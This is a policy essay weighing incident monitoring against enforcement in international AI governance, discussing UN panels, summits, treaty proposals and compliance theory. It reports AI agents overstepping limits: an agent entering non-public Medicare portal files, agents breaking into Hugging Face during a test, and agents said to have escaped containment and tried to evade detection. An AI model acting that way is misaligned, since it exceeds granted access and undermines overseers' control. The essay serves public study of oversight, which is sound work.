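# Monitoring first or enforcement first: the order of steps in international AI governance

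## What monitoring and enforcement mean here, and what exists in late 2026

International AI governance consists of the agreements, institutions and regular meetings through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Most of it is voluntary. In February 2026, for example, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in New Delhi in favour of secure and trustworthy AI, but according to The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) they made no concrete commitment to regulate it. People who want something firmer disagree about what to build, and much of their disagreement is about order. Should an international body start with a system that detects and reports AI incidents and shares warnings, and only later acquire the means to make companies and states obey rules? Or must the two be introduced together,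 or the rules and penalties first?

The Australian government faced this question in practice in 2026. In June an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia. The agent, built by the American company OpenAI, got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It reached non-public files as well as public ones, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered a forensic investigation, expressed "extreme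 concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked why the notice had taken so long. The Australian government may have contributed to the delay, since emails and texts cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra too.

Some jurisdictions, including the European Union and California, require AI developers to report certain incidents to authorities there, but no UN body could have demanded a report from OpenAI on Australia's behalf. Australia can investigate its own servers, but OpenAI holds the record of the agent's instructions and the steps it took. To compel a remedy, Australian courts can apply Australian law to whatever business OpenAI does in the country. Beyond that, Australia depends on the company's goodwill or on the American authorities.

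### From a report to a penalty

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The Medicare case was an incident if unauthorised entry to a government system is itself a harm. If harm requires injured people, lost money or exposed patient records, the case was closer to a near miss, since both Australia and OpenAI say they have no evidence that the agent opened personal records. A reporting system that covers both kinds of event lets people report a case like this without first deciding which kind it was.

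Six separate functions lie between such an event and a penalty. One institution could perform all of them, or they could be divided among six.

1. Receive a report. A company, a victim or an outside researcher tells some authority that something has gone wrong. Where the law obliges them to do so within a set time, they have a duty to report, and the condition that starts the clock is a trigger. The choice of trigger matters a good deal. A clock that starts when an agent enters a foreign system gives a different deadline from one that starts when the company notices.

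2. Confirm it. Investigators check whether the event happened as described. In the Medicare case this proved harder than one might expect. Albanese said that the agent had also written files to an internal server; OpenAI's published account, as Novaknown summarises it, covers only aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In late September the forensic investigators had not yet settled the point.

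3. Warn others. Somebody passes on what other people need in order to protect themselves. Here that would include any government running a statistics portal with a similar weakness. The sender has to decide how much to hold back, because a precise description of a weakness is also a set of directions for exploiting it.

4. Coordinate the emergency response. People act to contain the incident and help those affected: they stop the agent, close the entry point, restore what it damaged. If one country cannot manage alone, it passes the incident to international coordination, a step known as escalation. The ability to do any of this is very unequal. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures that credit high-income countries with 500 incident response teams and low-income countries with six, as Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as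 risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) recorded.

5. Find that a rule was broken. This takes a rule that existed beforehand, evidence of what the company or state did, and someone with the authority to compare the two.

6. Impose a consequence. The company pays a fine or loses access to a market; a state faces sanctions.

Incident monitoring means receiving reports of incidents, confirming them and warning the people who need to know. It happens whether or not anyone broke a rule, and it ends once those people have the information. Enforcement means only imposing consequences. Between the two come the emergency response and compliance verification, which means checking whether a company or state is keeping an agreed rule, for instance by inspecting a laboratory or measuring how much computing power it uses.

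Monitoring covers incidents, while verification checks whether a developer complied with the rules. People often confuse the two because both involve outsiders questioning the company. An investigator could establish every fact about the Medicare breach without judging whether OpenAI had broken a law. A developer could also skip a safety test that an agreement required and release a model that never harms anyone. That omission would matter to an inspector, but a system that only responds to incidents would miss it.

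Enforcement can begin at the reporting stage, because a duty to report is itself a rule that a company breaks by staying silent. If the law fines companies for not reporting, monitoring already includes a small amount of enforcement. Legislators can also offer a safe harbour, a promise that nobody will use a prompt and honest report to punish the company that made it. Two people who both support "monitoring first" could therefore want quite different institutions, so anyone who proposes it still has to say whether companies may decline to report and what happens to them if they do.

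The word "response" is similarly ambiguous. To an engineer it means containment, but to a minister speaking after a breach it may well mean punishment. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, supported measures that could serve both purposes at the AI safety summit her government held with the UN in Bridgetown in November 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), an interviewer asked her whether an AI developer should have to pay when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should hold a "kill switch" to shut out the developer's models in an emergency. She answered yes to both and added that the power to say "No more" should be a condition of the sale. The payment is a consequence, while the switch is containment for as long as the agent is loose in the bank's computers. If the government then keeps the models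 shut out for another six months to punish the company, the switch has become a loss of market access, which is enforcement. An agreement that gives states a right to "respond" would need to specify when containment ends and enforcement begins.

### The possible orders

In any single case, the functions happen roughly in the order given, because nobody can fairly fine a company for an unconfirmed event. That doesn't mean states must build the institutions in that order. A city can have a building code with fines before it has a fire brigade, or the reverse, and either order will save some houses.

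States could build monitoring first. They would set up the channels for reports, warnings and emergency help, learn from them what goes wrong, and decide on penalties afterwards. They could instead start with enforcement, agreeing on a few rules and the penalties for breaking them, perhaps with inspectors to check compliance, and expect the exchange of incident reports to follow. Or they could insist on both together, so that no company or state enters the reporting system without also accepting the penalties.

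Another option is to build monitoring now and draft the enforcement rules at the same time, but wait to adopt the rules until governments are ready, for example after a serious incident. This resembles a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and creates institutions but leaves binding limits to later agreements called protocols. But countries can sign a framework convention before any protocol has been drafted.

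Finally, states could decline to create any global body. The present United States government takes a position close to this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same government has made a narrow arrangement with China about AI incidents, so it evidently does not object to every exchange of information between states.

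Actual proposals are often vaguer than these five. In January 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, advised the UN on its new AI meetings and asked for a "sequenced" roadmap. The term accepts that order matters but is compatible with nearly any order.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created both of its standing AI forums in a single resolution, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits them to non-military uses of AI and lists what each may do. Neither list includes demanding reports, inspecting laboratories or punishing breaches.

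The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They assess existing research and publish one summary report a year, and briefs on particular subjects when they see a need. Their co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Their findings may bear on policy but may not prescribe it. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), which the members presented in Geneva in July, restates this limit.

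The Panel's first brief, issued on 21 September, made the scope of this mandate clearer. It concerned AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers, during a test that OpenAI had started. Its main findings were that OpenAI's safeguards had not kept pace with the agents and that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). The members also reviewed how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity handle incident reports, and warned that such practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

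This is valuable, and it is the nearest thing the UN has to an accident investigation for AI, but it came about two months after the events. A warning service would have to work within hours or days, and it would need a right to information, which the Panel lacks. OpenAI could have said nothing without breaching the resolution. The General Assembly requires disclosure only from candidates for the Panel, who must declare their conflicts of interest.

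The other forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss cooperation and exchange experience. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

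Guterres opened the meeting with safety as the first of four priorities. According to a United Nations release, he asked countries to align on how to test systems, measure risk and "assign responsibility", the last of which at least points towards enforcement. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four more general areas where the co-chairs saw agreement among delegations: the promise of AI for development if countries weigh it against the risks, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children in particular, and the need for cooperation, since no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four concerns incident reporting or penalties.

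Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the Dialogue's work on safety and wanted more than that. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they asked for independent tests before release and for clear monitoring and reporting of incidents after it. They also complained that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them work on separate tracks. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, but Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a formal channel for bringing its evidence into the negotiations.

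They may get an opening at the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. After the Geneva meeting, the co-chairs only had to write a summary. For 2027, the General Assembly has asked the co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas". Governments could choose incident reporting as one of those areas, but the result would still be advice. It would go into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue, so a state that wanted to attach a permanent reporting office to either of them would be relying on a mandate that might not be renewed.

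### The Bridgetown summit and the Security Council

The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, a one-day meeting on 23 November 2026, created no new institution. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and expected about 150 participants, including ministers, company executives, heads of national AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The summit matters for the question of order because Guterres asked states to draw up a framework for managing AI risk within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him as asking for a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" with "independent and credible oversight". The UN's own news service, in an article that allAfrica carried, reports that he called on states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, which would be much easier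 to do within a year.

The proposed framework covers several links of the chain. Guterres wants states to share safety measures and standards, test AI systems in compatible ways, set minimum transparency requirements, and arrange independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He also said, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would let countries learn from one another. Such openness would amount to incident monitoring. Independent evaluation is closer to compliance verification, at least once there is an agreed standard to evaluate against. The listed elements do not include penalties.

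"Oversight" could mean anything from an annual letter raising concerns to inspections with a right of entry. Gill's description before the summit suggests one of the milder forms. He said the framework is neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries can use it to build up their own arrangements for AI safety. On that reading, it could recommend that companies report incidents, but they would have to do so only if a national legislature required it, and any fines would come under national law.

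At the summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they gain access to markets. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. If governments did this, they would have a means of enforcement without a global body, provided that their markets were large enough to matter to the companies. The Call to Action that came out of Bridgetown is milder. It urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

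Guterres's term ends on 31 December, and the UN had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke in Barbados. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists continuing his AI initiatives among his successor's key tasks. The AFP report in The Express Tribune is more pessimistic, describing international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. That seems right about regulation with penalties, but less clearly right about the exchange of warnings, from which both governments stand to gain.

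On 24 November Guterres took the proposal to the Security Council and went somewhat further, asking for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" and saying that the companies that build AI systems must be held accountable. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as arguing that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". Over two days he thus asked for both incident monitoring and company accountability, without saying which should come first.

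Unlike other UN bodies, the Security Council has enforcement powers under the UN Charter. Once it has found a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions that bind every member state. On 23 September, the Council held its first briefing specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued there that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, falls within the Council's remit because it gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise. But the Council's measures are poorly suited to making a company file a report on time, and any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them.

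## The case for building emergency monitoring first

No international body can compel a company to report an AI incident on time, and governments disagree about whether one should have that power. One response is to start with what companies and governments will do voluntarily and leave penalties for later. Few people have defended exactly this order in print, and several texts that appear to support it propose something slightly different. These texts still supply most of the material for a strong argument, which has four premises.

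### Four premises

States accept information-sharing sooner than coercion. A government that joins a warning network controls what it sends and can leave if dissatisfied, while a government that accepts penalties gives other states power over its companies. The best recent evidence is the channel for AI incidents that the White House announced with China on 25 September 2026, two days after Kratsios warned the Security Council against global governance. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, economic officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats before the summit. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications,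 so they probably regard the channel as crisis management rather than a first step towards regulation.

This evidence is good but narrow. The quoted statements neither define an incident nor set a deadline for reporting one, and Australia could not use a direct line between Washington and Beijing. Some states are willing to go further. On 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries issued a joint call for stronger oversight of AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). So the premise is about the United States and China. It matters because the leading developers are in those two countries, and the other 20 countries could punish those developers only through their own markets.

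Rules written without incident data are likely to be bad. Suppose that in early 2026 diplomats had drafted a sensible-looking treaty requiring developers to test every model before release. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A rule that took effect at release would not have covered them, and a rule that simply required more testing would have created more chances for the same thing to happen. Drafters who had read a few dozen reports of agents misbehaving in tests would have known to regulate the test environment as well.

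*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) offers some support for building monitoring first. It is the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts whom Guterres convened in 2023 to propose options for governing AI. The group concluded from the history of climate negotiations that states need a shared scientific understanding of a problem before they will accept a common policy. But scientific assessment can draw on laboratory tests as well as incidents, and for the worst risks it has to, because rules against catastrophes should not wait until many have happened. The case for monitoring first is therefore strongest for harms that are frequent and survivable.

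Joint work on incident reports builds the staff and the trust that enforcement will need. An office that handles these reports has to employ engineers who can read an agent's logs, investigators who can preserve evidence on a foreign server and lawyers who know what each country allows them to share. Inspectors would need much the same skills. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before such a crisis comes. Officials who have exchanged routine reports know whom to call about the next one and have some idea how far to trust the answer.

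The reporting office's staff and skills would carry over into an enforcement system, but companies' trust might not. Companies may trust the office because it cannot punish them, and they may report less if it later gains that power or passes its files to someone who has it.

Finally, a warning system can save lives even if enforcement never comes. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. If it had told a shared warning service in the first week, every government with a similar statistics portal could have looked for the weakness and fixed it, whatever Australian courts later decided. As far as anyone knows, the Medicare breach injured nobody. An agent loose in a hospital's systems or a power grid could do much more harm, and a fine two years later would not help the people harmed. Warnings are only useful to recipients who can act on them, and low-income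 countries have very few incident response teams, which is a reason to fund more of them.

Two of these premises, that states will accept monitoring soon and that it is worth having by itself, are enough to justify starting it now. They do not justify postponing enforcement, because governments can work on both at once. Supporters of delaying enforcement have to show either that later rules would be better because people would have learned more by then, or that demanding penalties now would drive the United States and China away from the monitoring system too. Much of the disagreement about order is over whether either claim is true.

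### The Advisory Body's two reports

The 2023 interim version of *Governing AI for Humanity*, which the UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence finalized in 2024, can be read as something like a UN endorsement of monitoring first. It lists seven functions for international institutions. Function 6 is to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response, and function 7 is "compliance and accountability based on norms". The numbering is not necessarily a timetable, however.

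But the experts' diagram ranks the functions by institutional "hardness", not by time, with scientific assessment at the bottom, reporting and peer review near the top, and compliance above that. Harder functions presumably take longer to agree on, but the experts never advised states to finish one level before starting the next.

They did estimate how long it might take to set up each of 15 more detailed tasks, but these estimates don't support building monitoring first. Scientific assessment would take six to 12 months. Emergency response, enforcement and compliance verification would each take more than 36 months, so the table doesn't rank them. Negotiating norms, including binding ones, would take 24 to 36 months, less time than emergency response.

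The task that the experts called "enforcement" consists of mutual reassurance, information-sharing, dispute resolution and liability schemes, and they assigned it to function 6, alongside emergency response. Its description doesn't mention fines or sanctions, though a liability scheme could make a company pay. Someone who read only the headings could therefore cite the same table to support either monitoring first or enforcement first.

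A better argument for beginning with monitoring is that the experts were sure it was needed but undecided about global enforcement. They wrote that the world "must" create capabilities to monitor, report and respond rapidly to threats to international stability, and suggested borrowing from the way the World Health Organization tracks disease. They wrote only that they "cannot rule out" the need for binding global norms and enforcement. They were less hesitant about enforcement at the national level, saying that self-regulation was not enough and that member states had to enforce binding norms consistently.

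In the final report, the experts were more cautious. They recommended no new agency for the time being, for either monitoring or enforcement, because nobody had yet made the case for one with "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers" and states had little appetite for an expensive organisation. They suggested a watching brief as "a reasonable first step", with distinguished experts looking out for emerging dangers.

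They did want states to share information about AI incidents, but only voluntarily, at a policy dialogue held twice a year, and only when an incident had stretched or exceeded a government's capacity to respond. The experts were inconsistent about when this sharing would begin. The formal recommendation lists it among the dialogue's purposes from the launch, while the closing discussion of institutions describes it as developing "over time". Either way, governments meeting every six months could learn from past incidents but could hardly warn one another of a current one.

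The experts thought that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might have to consider a stronger institution that could monitor, receive reports, verify and enforce. They also grouped emergency response with enforcement as "harder functions". The final report therefore puts science and discussion first, followed if necessary by monitoring and enforcement together in one institution.

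### The Venice statement

The clearest statement of the order of steps comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of scientists from China, North America and elsewhere. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao were among the participants in the third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024. In the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the participants asked each state, "as an initial step", to give a domestic authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks. They said these authorities should then work together on a global contingency plan. "In the longer term", they wanted states to build an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe.

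The participants also proposed an international body to bring the national authorities together. It would ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of preparedness measures: model registration, disclosure, and tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response. Over time, the body could commit to verification methods for enforcing safety standards, and states could back these with penalties such as loss of market access.

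This is a monitoring-first approach, with two qualifications. Registration and tripwires go beyond incident monitoring because they place duties on developers before anything has gone wrong. A state that agreed to them would be accepting some rules from the first day, and someone would have to check whether it followed them. The participants also wanted states to require regular testing and independent audits under national law, and did not defer these to a later stage. So they postponed mainly international enforcement.

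According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the Venice meeting concentrated on how to enforce the red lines for AI development drawn at an earlier meeting in Beijing. The participants seem to have put off enforcement partly because states cannot fairly punish one another for breaking a safety agreement until they can check who has kept it. They thought the methods for checking still needed a good deal of research, and asked governments and philanthropists to fund it, eventually with a significant fraction of what the world spends on AI research and development.

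Even if states were willing to accept enforcement, there would be a technical reason to build monitoring first. A warning network can run on existing technology, since a company can describe an incident in an ordinary encrypted message. Confirming that a foreign data centre has not trained a forbidden model is much harder. This reason will weaken as verification improves, and it does not apply to rules that are already easy to check, such as a requirement to report a known incident within 72 hours.

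### Belfield's path to an international agency

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, sets out a five-phase route to an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In a paper dated September 2024, which he posted in July 2025, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes this sequence:

1. National AI safety institutes evaluate the next generation of frontier models.
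2. The institutes form a network, share data and test models together.
3. Governments use international AI summits to agree on safeguards, which are common safety standards.
4. An agency begins to monitor whether companies and states comply with them.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

"Monitoring" in the fourth phase means compliance verification. The agency might check whether a company had published a safety policy as promised, or use cryptographic methods to detect an undeclared training run. This would happen after governments had agreed on the safeguards, so it is a mistake to cite the paper in support of "monitoring before rules". None of the phases consists of incident reporting.

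The paper supports the case indirectly. Belfield expects independent evaluations to show how dangerous the models are, so that governments can use evidence to settle questions they would otherwise argue about. He also expects cooperation to lead to rules. If several institutes agree on the best way to test for some danger and their governments adopt it, they have in effect created an international standard. Tests serve the purpose here that supporters of monitoring first assign to incident reports, and they can do so before anyone is hurt. Institutes could learn from both.

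He relies mostly on computer chips for enforcement. States without a certified system of regulation would lose the right to import the most advanced chips. This penalty belongs to a separate agreement, which would reinforce the agency's standards only in its last phase. Like monitoring first, his plan moves from voluntary cooperation towards coercion, but it begins with the models rather than with incidents.

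### Bengio and Altman at the Security Council

Two years after Venice, a leading scientist and the head of a company that had incidents of its own to report both called for shared incident reporting at the Security Council. The scientist, Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, asked on 23 September 2026 for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* presents these as part of holding companies accountable, not as a first step with penalties to come later. It also says that developers must report all security incidents, that frontier AI should require a licence, as medicine and aviation do, and that liability insurance should be compulsory. A regulator who can grant a licence can normally withdraw it, so Bengio was proposing enforcement that includes a reporting system.

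Altman's speech is closer to monitoring first. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he called for accurate and rapid systems to report and classify incidents, and for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. He also wanted secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share new weaknesses and threats, which would meet much of the need for warnings. In Xinhua's summary, he proposed neither a penalty for companies that report late nor an order of steps.

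The Center on International Cooperation points out that Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach on the same day. Support from a company that has just been so late in notifying a government is weak evidence that a system without fines would be enough, because the company has an obvious interest in avoiding them. But it would be unfair to dismiss a good proposal because of who made it.

Two other executives at the meeting combined the functions differently. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. He proposed it alongside ways to verify commitments and narrow prohibitions that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company had been affected by an incident, suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent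 did. All four speakers wanted better information about incidents, so this part of the case has unusually broad support, but there is much less support for delaying enforcement.

### Why states break agreements

The theory that best supports delaying enforcement comes from *On Compliance*, a 1993 paper by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American scholars who had both served in government. They argued that states generally try to keep their treaties because they join voluntarily, after helping to shape the terms to their own interests. Officials also save effort by following an established rule instead of recalculating the advantages each time, and most governments feel some obligation to keep their agreements.

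Chayes and Chayes held that when states fall short of their treaty obligations, they have seldom decided to cheat. The treaty may be ambiguous, so that two governments read it differently in good faith. A government may lack the money, expertise or administrative reach to do what it promised. Or the treaty may require social and economic changes that take years, so a state can look like a violator while it is on its way to complying. Penalties do little to fix these problems. Clearer rules, regular reporting, technical help and patient discussion of what went wrong do more and cost less. This view became known as the managerial theory of compliance because it treats a breach more as a problem to manage than as an offence to punish.

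Building emergency monitoring first suits international AI governance quite well. Governments do not share a definition of an incident, many have hardly anyone who could investigate one, and national laws take time to pass. An international office that answered questions, trained investigators and circulated reports would address all three problems, whereas fines would not give a government the response team it lacks.

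The managerial theory has limits as a defence of monitoring first. Chayes and Chayes wrote about states, whereas companies hold most of the information about AI incidents. If OpenAI's notice was late because nobody there knew which event started the clock or which office in Canberra to call, a clear trigger and a telephone number would have solved the problem. Better information would not have helped if someone at the company understood the situation and chose to wait. The theory is about the first kind of case, which Chayes and Chayes believed was the more common one among states. Their study of treaties provides little evidence about whether it is also more common among AI developers.

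The theory also assumes that rules exist. It recommends helping states follow a treaty rather than penalizing them, but it does not recommend postponing the treaty. If unclear rules are a main cause of breaches, that is a reason to write clear rules early. Critics add that states comply so readily because most treaties require little of them, and that more demanding agreements need penalties.

### Monitoring as a substitute for control

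The most worrying objection to monitoring first is that governments might succeed in setting it up and then go no further. Political attention is scarce, and AI currently has a lot of it. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. If governments use that attention to set up an incident hotline, they can tell voters that they have acted, and companies can point to their reports as proof of good behaviour. By the time it is clear that warnings are not enough, ministers may have moved on, and the companies will be richer and harder to regulate.

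One reply is that the participants in Venice set out the later stages in the same document as the first, and said that in the long run states "will need to go further". Anyone who tried to stop at emergency preparedness would be departing from the plan. This offers some protection, though it rests on one sentence in a non-binding statement.

Belfield argues that once the early structures exist, they will themselves create pressure to close loopholes, harmonise standards and prevent free-riding. A company that pays for thorough tests and honest reports may ask governments to make both compulsory so that it does not lose business to rivals that skip them. But the same company might prefer to cut its own costs, and an office that depends on voluntary reports has a reason not to antagonise the people who send them.

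A third reply is that if states refuse to exchange warnings until they have agreed on penalties, they could go many years with neither. This is a persuasive answer to people who would hold monitoring back as a bargaining chip, but not to those who would start monitoring now and negotiate penalties at the same time.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence warned that if states hold off until a danger has appeared, they may act too late to stop it. It suggested thresholds at which states might start a formal process towards a stronger institution, including the prospect of someone developing AI systems beyond control or containment, and the use of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state. It also mentioned signs of superintelligence.

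A test of this safeguard came on 23 September, when Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had escaped their individual containment and tried to evade detection. This may not amount to a prospect of uncontainable AI, but it is at least close enough to justify a formal discussion of the threshold. Governments have not opened negotiations on an agency, and the framework that Guterres has asked them for is not meant to be a treaty. The experts had left any decision to member states and attached no consequence to crossing a threshold. To meet the objection, supporters of monitoring first would have to attach a consequence, such as a deadline for starting negotiations on enforcement.

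## The case for enforcement from the start

A deadline for opening negotiations would still leave companies free to build what they liked until the negotiations ended, which could take years. People who want enforcement from the start consider that interval the most dangerous part of the plan. They want states to agree first on a few prohibitions, a way to check compliance and consequences for violations. They consider incident reporting useful but secondary.

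### Irreversible harm, rivalry and weak institutions

Incident monitoring is a form of trial and error, which works only if people survive the errors. The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised this objection when he signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), warning that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". If a model helps someone release an engineered virus, or permanently escapes human control, a prompt and accurate report won't undo the harm.

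Supporters of monitoring can answer that smaller accidents usually come first, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were such a warning. But the warnings would have to be clear enough to act on and early enough to leave time to act. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so states should set cautious limits now. They add that if states stop before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, they need to control only training. Afterwards they would also have to control the computers that could run it, which is much more intrusive.

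This argument supports the power to stop a project in advance, through licences, inspections and orders to halt backed by the threat of punishment. It justifies fines alone less well. A fine imposed after an irreversible disaster comes too late, just as an incident report does, and the prospect of one won't much worry a developer who sincerely believes that its model is safe.

Competition is a second reason to start with enforcement. A company that holds back a model for more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government that restrains its own companies may lose its lead to another country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause, with no means of restraining anyone else, might last a couple of years. Each competitor could therefore want a limit that binds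 everyone but refuse to adopt it alone. Incident reports don't change this, because a company can know the risks of a rushed release and go ahead anyway. Competition is less of an obstacle to reporting itself, since a company loses far less by filing an honest report than by shelving its best model.

Finally, a body that starts without enforcement powers may never acquire any. It hires people for the work it is allowed to do, and the companies that find it harmless will defend it as it is. Political leaders also have reasons not to strengthen it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) observe in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that politicians who expect they will one day want to break a trade rule, perhaps in a recession, prefer penalties low enough to let them.

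The same three political scientists also give a counterexample, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947. A country could veto a ruling against itself, and members used the agreement's sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced it, authorises retaliation almost automatically. So states can strengthen a weak institution, but in this case they took nearly half a century.

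### Red lines, conditional pauses and a ban

The best-known demand for early enforcement is the red-lines call, which two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms". Red lines are prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances.

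Enforcement would begin when someone crossed a line. The organisers left scientists and diplomats to decide what the lines should be, but gave examples, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, or building systems that can copy themselves without permission or that nobody can switch off. For monitoring, they suggested an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to design audits and check compliance. National governments would license advanced systems and impose "severe penalties" on companies. The organisers did not say how severe the penalties should be, or what would happen to a state that did not penalise its own companies.

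With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the agreement does not exist. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at the February summit in India and that the Geneva Dialogue would produce a list in July, but neither happened. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for red lines on 7 September. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) adds that he also wanted independent verification, and that he addressed the governments that host AI companies and those in their supply chains. Xinhua reported that Guterres told the Security Council in late November that states needed to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems". He also repeated his call to open negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons, which are on the campaign's list of examples.

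The deadline was always optimistic. Under the organisers' own timetable, states would only have begun negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026, after a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers. Disagreement about what the red lines should cover isn't the obvious obstacle either. Participants in six workshops kept naming the same six areas, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, though people who attend a workshop on red lines are probably inclined to agree. The missed deadline is weak evidence about whether red lines are wise, but it fits the monitoring-first view of what states will accept, because in the same period the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

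*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a more detailed "conditional AI safety treaty". Its requirements would apply when the compute used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations, exceeded a threshold. The developer would then need to satisfy a national AI safety institute, which would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much each used, and inspectors could visit data centres.

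If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause, which is why the treaty is called conditional. A pause is a mild punishment, but it takes effect before the harm, as the argument from irreversibility requires. Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to the member states and set no penalty for a state that lets its companies continue development.

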